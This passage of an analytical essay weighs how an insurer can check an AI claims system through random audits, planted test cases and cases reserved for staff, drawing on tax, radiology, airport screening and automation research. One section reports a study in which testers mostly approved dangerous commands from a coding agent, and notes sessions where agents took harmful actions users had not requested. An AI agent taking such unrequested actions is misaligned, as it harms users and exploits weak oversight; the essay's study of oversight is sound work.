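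Always taking the highest prediction brought in the most money, which seems to conflict with Revelas and colleagues' warning. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns vary so much, and the model errs so often, that even this greedy method selects a wide range of returns. They add that this might not hold in a larger population. Random selection may or may not pay for itself through better targeting, so the stronger reason to use it is the estimate it provides.

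In the last two columns, the least biased method also has by far the widest spread. Squaring the two figures, adding them and taking the square root gives a typical miss of about 31 per cent for adaptive bin sampling and 10 per cent for the mixed method. Henderson and colleagues still reject the biased methods for public agencies, which often have to produce unbiased figures. An insurer can choose differently, but a wide spread shrinks as audits accumulate, whereas bias may persist, and the insurer can't see it without a random sample to compare.

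The IRS has shrunk the sample of tax returns it audits for research and now uses AI models to help select it, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2014, and to about 4,000 for 2021. Of those 4,000, the IRS drew 1,500 at random from subgroups so that every return had a chance of selection, and chose the other 2,500 from returns likely to yield a large change in tax. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain. For one important tax credit, the number of audited returns fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500.

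The IRS also corrects for what its examiners miss. It compares examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raises the total to match. For 2014 to 2016, this increased the estimate of tax lost through individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies that examiners found only about half of the lost tax.

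That figure could be too low if every examiner overlooks some scheme, because the hypothetical best examiner would overlook it too. It could be too high if the toughest examiners see evasion where there is none, because the correction applies their mistake to everyone. The IRS cannot check by auditing the same taxpayer twice, but the insurer can give the same claim to as many auditors as it likes.

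The results of random audits can also go out of date. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the tax gap projection for 2022 still rests partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that the IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025. Tax audits can take years, but a claims team can audit decisions the day after they are made, so its estimates should be more current.

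### What the auditors themselves learn

Random audits can give an organisation an error rate with a known margin, provided that it measures audit sensitivity. The laboratory and tax studies don't show whether audits also give the auditors situation awareness. They measured missed lesions and unpaid dollars, but the reviewers were never stopped and asked what was typical that month or what had changed.

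Utagawa and colleagues come closest to claiming that audits help people keep an overview. They write that rereading 10 per cent of slides "is supposed" to help maintain cytologists' attention in monotonous work, but they didn't measure attention, and attention to slides would be only part of an overview.

The IRS provides some evidence that an organisation can learn from audits without its auditors learning much. GAO found that officials in the division whose examiners carry out the research audits were unfamiliar with the correction for missed evasion. The research office said it didn't tell the operating divisions where examiners might be missing things. By July 2025 the IRS reported that it and those divisions were discussing interim results of work on a new method.

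There is still good reason to expect some benefit, because a random sample fairly represents the stream of claims, unlike the queue of hard claims. If all 15 people share the 95 audits, each spends 25 minutes a day on them and sees about six ordinary claims a day, or about 127 a month. If the insurer gives the whole job to one auditor, the staff time and the error rate are the same, but the other 14 people see no ordinary claims.

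The insurer could fairly easily test whether the audits improve awareness. It could give the audits to half the team for three months, then ask everyone the same questions about recent machine-handled claims and score the answers against the log. Without such a test, the insurer gets an error rate for the 6.3 per cent of staff time the audits take, and any gain in awareness is plausible but unmeasured.

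## Whether reviewers notice the errors in front of them

A random audit catches a wrong decision only if the adjuster reviewing it notices the error. About two of the 95 claims in the daily audit were decided wrongly, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

### Missing what is rare

In the best-known demonstration, in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for targets in crowded pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and his colleagues proposed that people who keep answering "nothing there" get quicker at it, until they give up each search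 too soon to find anything.

Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 people, who looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Ten of them could not change an answer once they had given it. They missed 10 per cent of the tools when half the displays had one, 19 per cent when a tenth did, and 31 per cent when one in fifty did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent in the same three conditions. So in many of the misses, people had seen the tool, but too late to stop themselves pressing the wrong key.

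An undo button may not help much in a claims office, though the office should have one anyway. These volunteers took less than three seconds over each display, while an adjuster spends four minutes on a routine claim. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that the effect explained missed cancers, because a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers (15 of 50) in the clinic, but only 12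 per cent in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

The setting changed along with the prevalence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence. Evans and colleagues could hardly have avoided this, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer. They argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have narrowed the gap. But people who know they are in a study may look harder, which would have widened it.

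### Reluctance, inattention and feedback

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people can tell errors from sound cases from how willing they are to report one. If *H* is the share of errors a reviewer catches, *F* is the share of sound cases she wrongly flags, and *z* converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, then:

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

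criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher criterion (*c*) means a reviewer wants more evidence before she reports an error. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that *c* was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while discrimination (*d′*) did not reliably change. The true shift in *c* is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

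The mammography figures fit this only in part. Readers flagged 20 per cent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, so *c* was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. But *d′* was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 against 1.79. With only 50 cancers, that difference could be chance, or something about the clinic besides rarity may have made the cancers harder to pick out.

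If reluctance is the main cause, teaching auditors what errors look like will not help much, because they can already recognise them. The insurer should instead ask them to mark anything doubtful. This produces more false alarms, but the second adjuster who confirms each supposed error can reject them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets. Asking auditors to mark anything doubtful won't help those whose minds are wandering.

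Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, because such feedback keeps reminding them how rare the targets are. Claims auditors get hardly any feedback, so their reluctance may be milder than in the laboratory, or could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, as one category became rarer, stretched it to include more items. An auditor who seldom sees a bad decision might likewise start marking trivial departures from the manual. Checking a claim involves both looking for errors and judging what counts as one, so it is hard to predict which way a given team will drift.

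### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who work with AI agents face the same difficulty many times an hour. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command, and the user is supposed to stop dangerous commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on how well people do this.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

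Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped the dangerous command. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89 per cent of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable.

In real use, people approve 97 per cent of such prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. But it looks worse beside the experiment, where testers late in a session rejected about 5 per cent of dangerous prompts, close to the 3 per cent of ordinary prompts that users reject. These are different people doing different work, but the testers seem by then to have barely distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones.

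With so many testers, chance could account for only a couple of percentage points either side of 13.6. The figure is much less certain to apply to people working on their own projects. The testers had no code to lose, and some may have assumed that a test environment was harmless, which would make them less careful than a programmer at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make them more careful. We can't tell from the experiment which effect was larger. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check, so an independent replication would be useful.

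The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is hard to interpret because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. This matters less if the command appeared at a random point, but Anthropic does not say whether it did. The experiment also didn't vary how rare dangerous commands were, so it can't separate the prevalence effect from boredom or habit.

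Anthropic has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. So people working on their own code do let harmful actions through. But nobody counted the harmful actions that users stopped, so there is no detection rate to compare with 13.6 per cent.

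By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Mitchell and colleagues call the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

However, users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. Users can tell when a plan isn't what they wanted, but a single command may mean little to them. A user who rejects a plan may simply prefer another one, and might still have missed a dangerous step. Still, the contrast suggests that the claims team would think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small approvals.

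### How to plant a case

The insurer can't learn from these studies how many errors its own auditors miss. To find out, it needs to plant cases whose errors it already knows.

To test whether reviewers notice errors, the insurer needs claims that contain known ones. The easiest source is real mistakes that the machine made last year and that two adjusters have since confirmed. Evans and colleagues chose their cancers in much the same way. Screening had found some of them, and a biopsy had confirmed them. Others came from mammograms that a radiologist had passed a year or two before the diagnosis, although the tumour was visible in hindsight. The insurer could also change one detail in a sound claim, such as the policy's start date, but an error made this way is more likely to look artificial.

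The planted claim must then look like an ordinary one. Evans and colleagues gave each mammogram a false name, date of birth and patient number, and attached a suitable medical history. The insurer would do the same, and let a program choose at random when the claim joins the audit queue and who receives it. The insurer must also block the claim from the payment system, or it may send money to someone who doesn't exist.

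After the auditor answers, the program tells her that the claim was planted and what was wrong with it. Evans and colleagues revealed a planted case only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. That was enough to prevent false diagnoses, but nobody learned from a miss. If the insurer wants auditors to learn, it should reveal the misses too.

The score is the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches. It estimates audit sensitivity, which the insurer needs to correct its audited error rate. A reviewer who marked every claim as wrong would score 100 per cent, so the insurer also has to check how often she marks sound claims as wrong. It uses the 95 real claims in the daily audit for this.

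### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports have done this on a large scale for years. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, she must examine the bag again without the fake, because it could also contain a real weapon. If she misses the fake, she gets a message saying so, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

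Threat image projection, which inserts fake threats into the images of bags, is meant both to measure screeners' performance and to keep them alert. There is better evidence that it measures performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million projected images and the responses of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Fakes appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags. For 474 of the screeners, they also had results from covert tests, in which hired testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes were more likely to catch the real items.

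Earlier results were discouraging. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a modest correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another. Hofer and Schwaninger's 2005 analysis had also found that scores for cabin baggage were not consistent enough to separate good screeners from bad ones, perhaps because nearly everyone caught nearly all the fakes. Planted claims would have the same weakness if they contained only obvious errors, because nearly every reviewer would catch them.

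It is less clear whether planted cases also make people better at finding real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising false alarms. The added displays seem to work by making targets feel more common than they are, and the feedback was not essential.

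Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried against the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also raised false alarms. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases made screening no more sensitive than having two people screen. For an insurer that already knows its auditors miss half the errors, a second auditor may therefore work as well as planting cases, but would cost far more.

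### Fakes that look fake

Planted cases lose their value if reviewers learn to recognise them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

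Most of the images that looked wrong were ones in which the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray. Some flaw was visible in 65 per cent of these, compared with 8 per cent of the images with the weapon in a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose. The later covert tests support them, because the scores predicted who caught real weapons, which they would not have done if they measured only skill at spotting fakes.

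Planted claims should be easier to disguise than planted X-rays, since the insurer can reuse a complete file instead of inserting an error into another customer's. Some airport systems for checked luggage already do this by inserting a stored image of a whole bag. The more likely giveaways are details such as a garage that closed last year or a customer whose name brings up no other records. The insurer can find such clues by asking a few adjusters to guess which of 40 claims are planted. If they do no better than chance, the disguise is good enough.

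### Errors nobody thought to plant

The objection that planted errors differ from real ones is harder to answer. Becker and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the target could be either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment may explain this result, since people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often in the extra displays and did not search more thoroughly overall.

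Players of the phone game Airport Scanner also seem to have adjusted to each illegal item's own frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, even though other illegal items kept appearing.

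An insurer that plants only wrong policy dates may therefore end up with auditors who are good mainly at checking policy dates. It can reduce this problem by planting every kind of error that complaints and audits have revealed, and by replacing the planted cases regularly. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. But the insurer cannot plant a kind of error that has not yet been discovered, and the machine's next software fault may well be of that kind. The score is best read as the share of familiar errors that auditors catch, which is probably higher than the share of all errors they catch.

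Double auditing would provide a check, because the insurer could compare what the first auditor missed with what the planted cases predict.

### Five planted claims a day

Suppose the insurer adds 5 planted claims to the 95 real ones that its team audits each day. At 4 minutes each, the planted claims take 20 minutes to review, or 0.33 per cent of staff time. If each also takes 15 minutes to prepare, that adds 75 minutes and brings the total to about 1.6 per cent. Sending each planted claim to all 15 people in turn would spread its preparation time over 15 readings and lower the total to about 0.4 per cent, but this works only if colleagues don't warn one another.

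The five planted claims also affect the detection rate they are meant to measure. They raise the number of wrong claims in the queue of 100 from about two to about seven, and the prevalence effect implies that auditors will catch a larger share of errors as a result. This does no harm while the planting continues, but the score would overstate how well the team did before it began or will do after it stops. Auditors could also conclude that the machine errs three times as often as it does, which is another reason to reveal every planted claim.

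In a month of 20 working days, the team reads 100 planted claims. If it catches half, the margin of error on its detection rate is about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct the audit figure. Estimating one person's rate takes far longer, because each reviewer receives a planted claim only once every three days.

| Planted claims per reviewer | Margin of error if she catches half | Working days needed at 5 a day |
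|---|---|---|
| 7 | ±37 points | 21 |
| 25 | ±20 points | 75 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 150 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 300 |

A useful estimate for one reviewer needs at least 50 planted claims, and preferably 100. Buser and colleagues also arrived at about 100, using a different method. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. It reached 0.7 after roughly 100 images, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Their airport projected about 1,650 images per screener over the four years, so it could collect 100 in a few months, while the insurer would need 15 months.

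Planting 75 fake claims a day would be faster, giving every reviewer 100 within a month. Reading them would take 5 per cent of staff time, nearly as much as the audit itself, and they would make up 75 of the 170 claims in the queue. Auditors would then be right to treat any odd claim as a probable test.

### Scores as surveillance

Staff may reasonably object that secret tests are a way of watching them, and at airports this is partly true. European Union rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take extra training, and at many airports they must pass a test before they screen again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

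This may be justified where a single miss could bring down an aircraft, but only if the scores are accurate. Buser and colleagues note that a score with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, a test *k* times as long gives 0.7*k* ÷ (1 + 0.7(*k* − 1)), so reaching 0.8 takes about 170 cases and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At five planted claims a day, the insurer would need more than two years to reach 0.8 and nearly five to reach 0.9, and by then the reviewer might have improved, declined or left.

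A manager who acts sooner will sometimes punish reviewers for bad luck. Even if all 15 reviewers have a 50 per cent chance of catching each planted error, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one of them misses all seven of hers in a given month.

The insurer doesn't need individual scores to correct its audit, so it can report a team figure and show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer. It should also tell staff that the programme exists and keep secret only which cases are planted. Neither of the large studies needed more secrecy than that. The airport screeners knew that the system monitored them. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, yet none of them reported recognising a planted mammogram during nine months of ordinary work.

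## Giving some routine cases to people on purpose

Auditors judge answers that the machine has already given. An insurer can also deliberately give its staff some routine claims that the machine could decide, called *reserved cases*. The adjuster decides each of these claims without seeing the machine's answer or confidence score, and the customer receives the adjuster's decision.

An adjuster who decides a claim before seeing the AI's figure has to work out what caused the damage, what the policy covers and what the repair ought to cost. If she has already read that the AI has put a burst pipe at £840, she only has to ask whether £840 is unreasonable.

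An insurer might assign routine claims to people for any of three reasons. Deciding claims regularly may keep staff attentive to the process the machine runs, and it may maintain skills that would otherwise fade. It also produces human decisions on ordinary claims, which the insurer can use to check the router. Each reason needs its own evidence, and a scheme that suits one purpose can suit another badly.

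### Ten minutes back at the controls

Aviation researchers have long studied *adaptive automation*, which is similar to reserving cases for people. A task moves between the person and the machine during the work, either on a schedule or when something triggers the switch. The best-known test of whether this keeps people attentive is *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996).

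The participants spent three 30-minute sessions on the simulator task from Parasuraman's earlier study of the out-of-the-loop problem. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand and had to catch the engine faults that the automation missed. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes and then handed it back to the automation. A second group did the same, except that anyone who had been catching enough failures skipped the manual period. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the control groups. All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes, but the first two groups caught significantly more after the manual period.

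*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, includes an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment and gives the detection rates. Eighteen people with no pilot training caught about 35 per cent of the failures in the first 40 minutes. In the 40 minutes after the manual spell, the groups that had been offered it caught about 62 per cent. The same researchers had previously found that people caught over 75 per cent when they did the engine task by hand, so ten minutes of manual work recovered roughly two-thirds of the detection lost under automation. The effect is large, but an even split would put only six people in each group, and the 1996 sample may not have been identical.

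The benefit faded. According to Morrison's summary, detection returned to about its starting level and then declined again at much the same rate. In a follow-up, participants took the engine task back twice, and detection improved again after the second spell. Experienced pilots, who caught more failures to begin with, also gained from a single spell. The researchers suggested that repeated spells could remove the problem "for an indefinite period of time", but two spells are limited evidence for that.

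It is also unclear why the period of manual control worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Being responsible for the engines for ten minutes may have led people to give them higher priority. But the control group was not interrupted during those ten minutes, so a message reminding people to watch the engines might have worked as well.

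Renewed attention could help these participants because they could see the engine gauges. The claims team still can't see the 9,310 claims left to the machine, so an adjuster's sharper attention could help only if she then did something that let her see them, such as the daily audit. Scheduling reserved claims just before the audit would cost nothing extra, and the insurer could use planted cases to check whether it helped.

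### Shorter spells, more switches

Later experiments are less encouraging. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested 54 students over four 25-minute sessions and gave half of them repeated five-minute periods of manual control. That half caught more malfunctions and responded faster while they had the task, but the improvement did not last after they handed it back. Five minutes may be too short. The original effect may also be less robust than its reputation suggests, given how few people produced it. Jones's result makes it hard to accept the claim in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the effect on a computer, that the conditions for preventing complacency are "empirically well understood".

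Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during 90 minutes of work. When the automation was perfectly reliable, people looked at the automated task less and less. Planned periods of manual work greatly reduced this decline. People rarely notice what a gauge shows without looking at it, though looking doesn't guarantee that they will notice.

There is some evidence from professionals too. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*, tested a system that monitored 14 Italian air traffic controllers' brain activity and eye movements and handed tasks back when their vigilance dropped. Performance, self-ratings and physiological measures all showed that the controllers stayed more involved than when the automation remained at its highest level. The physiological evidence is partly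 circular, since similar signals triggered the switches. The method would also be hard to use in jobs such as claims adjusting, where few people would agree to wear electrodes.

An insurer probably doesn't need such precise timing. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues compared people whose brain signals triggered the switching with partners who received the same schedule of switches regardless of their state. Neither group performed better. Situation awareness was better with the brain-based system, but only among people prone to complacency about automation. Both groups switched equally often, so the comparison tests the timing of the switches, not whether switching helps.

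In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let some people turn the automation on themselves. These people reported a higher workload and managed resources worse than partners who had no control. This would suggest giving staff their reserved claims on a schedule. But in an experiment in Morrison's collection, performance suffered less when people controlled the switching. That analysis was only provisional, so the question of who should choose is open.

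That experiment also found that people who switched more often performed worse, but they may have switched more because they were struggling. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found no loss of manual performance when 24 people without pilot training changed between manual and automated control every ten minutes. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) is more cautious about moving people from active control to passive monitoring, particularly when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

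*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, is the broadest summary. Adaptive automation improved safety-related measures, including situation awareness and recovery from failures, by about 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). That would put the average person with adaptive automation ahead of about 62 per cent of those without it. The benefit is probably real but modest. The figure also averages quite different systems, many of which took work away from overloaded people, whereas reserved cases give work back to people.

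### Nineteen experienced doctors

None of Johnson's 35 studies measured whether people kept a skill over the long term. Only two asked participants to do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive support. The evidence about skill over months comes from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It compares only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent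 (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had more than 27 years of experience on average. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

But the patients changed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and AI exposure was still associated with 31 per cent lower odds of finding an adenoma. They could not adjust fully for the reason each patient came in, because it was unknown for 37 per cent of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and trends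 over time as possible explanations. The centres assigned AI at random by date only after they had it, so the comparison with the earlier period isn't randomised.

I'm not an expert in endoscopy, but I think two further details in the numbers count against lost skill as the full explanation.

The study period includes 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor, not counting the first 100 at each centre. A skill built up over 27 years seems unlikely to decay after so little help. It seems more likely that the doctors' habits changed, and that they searched less carefully because they had grown used to AI searching for them. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, although these are rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference.

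The study gives little support to reserving cases as a cure for deskilling. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47 per cent) without it. In effect, the centres reserved almost half of their cases for unaided doctors, and detection without AI fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided practice didn't prevent it, and an insurer that reserves 2 per cent of its claims is unlikely to do better. If something else caused the fall, the study isn't evidence of deskilling.

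### A follow-up in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Across 5,013 examinations, they recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
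|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before they had it, although the experienced doctors had averaged about 180 examinations with it, far more than the doctors in Poland. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after losing AI were 0.93 times their odds before they had it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is consistent with a moderate loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

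The Polish and Norwegian results may still be compatible, because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, and doctors could have become less careful about tiny ones without affecting the Norwegian figures. The Norwegian study also had a fixed order of phases, so trends over time could have affected its results too, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, likewise calls that study's result a reassuring signal. On balance, the case that AI assistance quickly erodes an expert's skill is weaker than it looked in 2025.

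### Flying by hand and learning to program

Doctors using AI still hold the instrument and examine every patient, but airline pilots have handed more of their work to automation, and for longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

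Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much each had lost. Still, the pattern fits what we might expect of the claims team, whose grasp of procedure will probably outlast its knowledge of what an ordinary claim looks like this year. Reserved claims would keep that knowledge current even if the team's skills never faded.

New recruits, by contrast, have no old skill to preserve. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and they weren't significantly faster at the task. The quiz came straight after a short task, so we don't know whether the gap would last. But the result is a reason for the insurer to send more of its reserved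 claims to recent recruits, who are still learning the work.

### Answers the machine did not influence

The third purpose, checking the router, does not depend on any claim about human psychology. If a program reserves claims at random, the insurer gets answers on ordinary claims from people the machine could not have influenced. It can compare those answers with what the machine would have decided and add them to the training data, which would otherwise cover only hard claims.

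These answers are independent, but they aren't necessarily right. Suppose the machine errs on 1 per cent of routine claims and people, who are busier and out of practice, err on 3 per cent. Suppose also that each claim has a yes-or-no answer and that the two make their mistakes independently. If the insurer reserves 190 claims a day, the person will be wrong and the machine right on about 5.6 of them, and the reverse will happen on about 1.8. They will therefore disagree on about 7.5 claims, or 3.9 per cent. An insurer that treated every disagreement as a machine error would put the machine's error rate at almost four times its true level. If it then retrained the machine on the human answers, it would teach the machine some of the staff's mistakes.

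Someone has to settle the disagreements before the insurer can use the answers as labels. Otherwise, the statistics are the same as for random audits, and the insurer must know each claim's chance of selection.

### The price of 190 claims

If staff handle 2 per cent of the 9,500 claims that would otherwise go to the machine each day, they take on 190 more claims. At 4 minutes each, these take 760 minutes, or 12.7 per cent of staff time, which is twice as long as the daily audit takes. To find the time, the team would have to leave 63 hard claims undecided each day, or the insurer would have to hire about two more people.

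Reserving these claims for people also means more customers get wrong decisions. People get 5.7 of the 190 daily claims wrong, whereas the machine would get 1.9 wrong. Over 250 working days, the extra 3.8 errors a day add up to 950 more customers a year with a wrong decision.

The insurer can catch these errors and more by comparing the adjuster's answer with the machine's before it tells the customer anything. The machine also decides the reserved claim, but the program hides its answer until the adjuster has committed to hers. If the two agree, the decision goes out; otherwise, a second adjuster looks at the claim. The 7.5 disagreements a day take 4 minutes each, which adds 30 minutes, or 0.5 per cent of staff time.

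| How the insurer decides the 190 claims | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1.9 |
| Person alone | 5.7 |
| Both, with a second adjuster who is right on 90% of disagreements | 0.8 |
| The same, but people also make half of the machine's errors | 1.5 |

Reserved claims are more accurate than those the machine handles alone when the first adjuster's answer is compared with the machine's and a second adjuster settles the disagreements. If people's errors are independent of the machine's, the second adjuster has to settle only about 75 per cent of disagreements correctly for the reserved claims to match the machine's accuracy. If people share half of the machine's errors, she has to settle about 83 per cent correctly, because the first adjuster and the machine then agree on a wrong answer about once a day and nobody reviews it.

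She should see the two answers without knowing which is the machine's. If she knows, and usually sides with the machine because it is usually right, she will dismiss the cases that would reveal its mistakes. The first adjuster should hear the outcome, because practice without correction may only make her more confident in her mistakes. With 7.5 disagreements a day among 15 people, each would get feedback about once every two days.

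In practice, two competent adjusters may value the same water damage at £800 and £850 without either being wrong, so the insurer has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. If it sets the limit too low, the second adjuster will spend her time on trivial differences. Staff may also take less care once they know that the comparison will catch many of their errors, and if their error rate rises to 6 per cent of claims, the number of disagreements will almost double.

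### Which cases, and how many

To check the router, the insurer should give every routine claim some chance of selection, most simply through a random draw. A random draw is an inefficient way to give adjusters practice, because most of the claims will be of common types, and an adjuster may learn little from her fortieth cracked windscreen claim of the month. It would be better to favour types that she hasn't seen lately, or that the insurer expects to matter soon, such as storm claims before winter. The insurer can serve both purposes by drawing most of the reserved claims at random, choosing the rest for practice, and recording which are which.

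Some claims should be left out of the scheme. If a family is waiting for emergency accommodation, for example, even a short delay for a second opinion is too long. But if the insurer excludes a whole category, it gets no labels for that category and will have to check the machine's work there in some other way.

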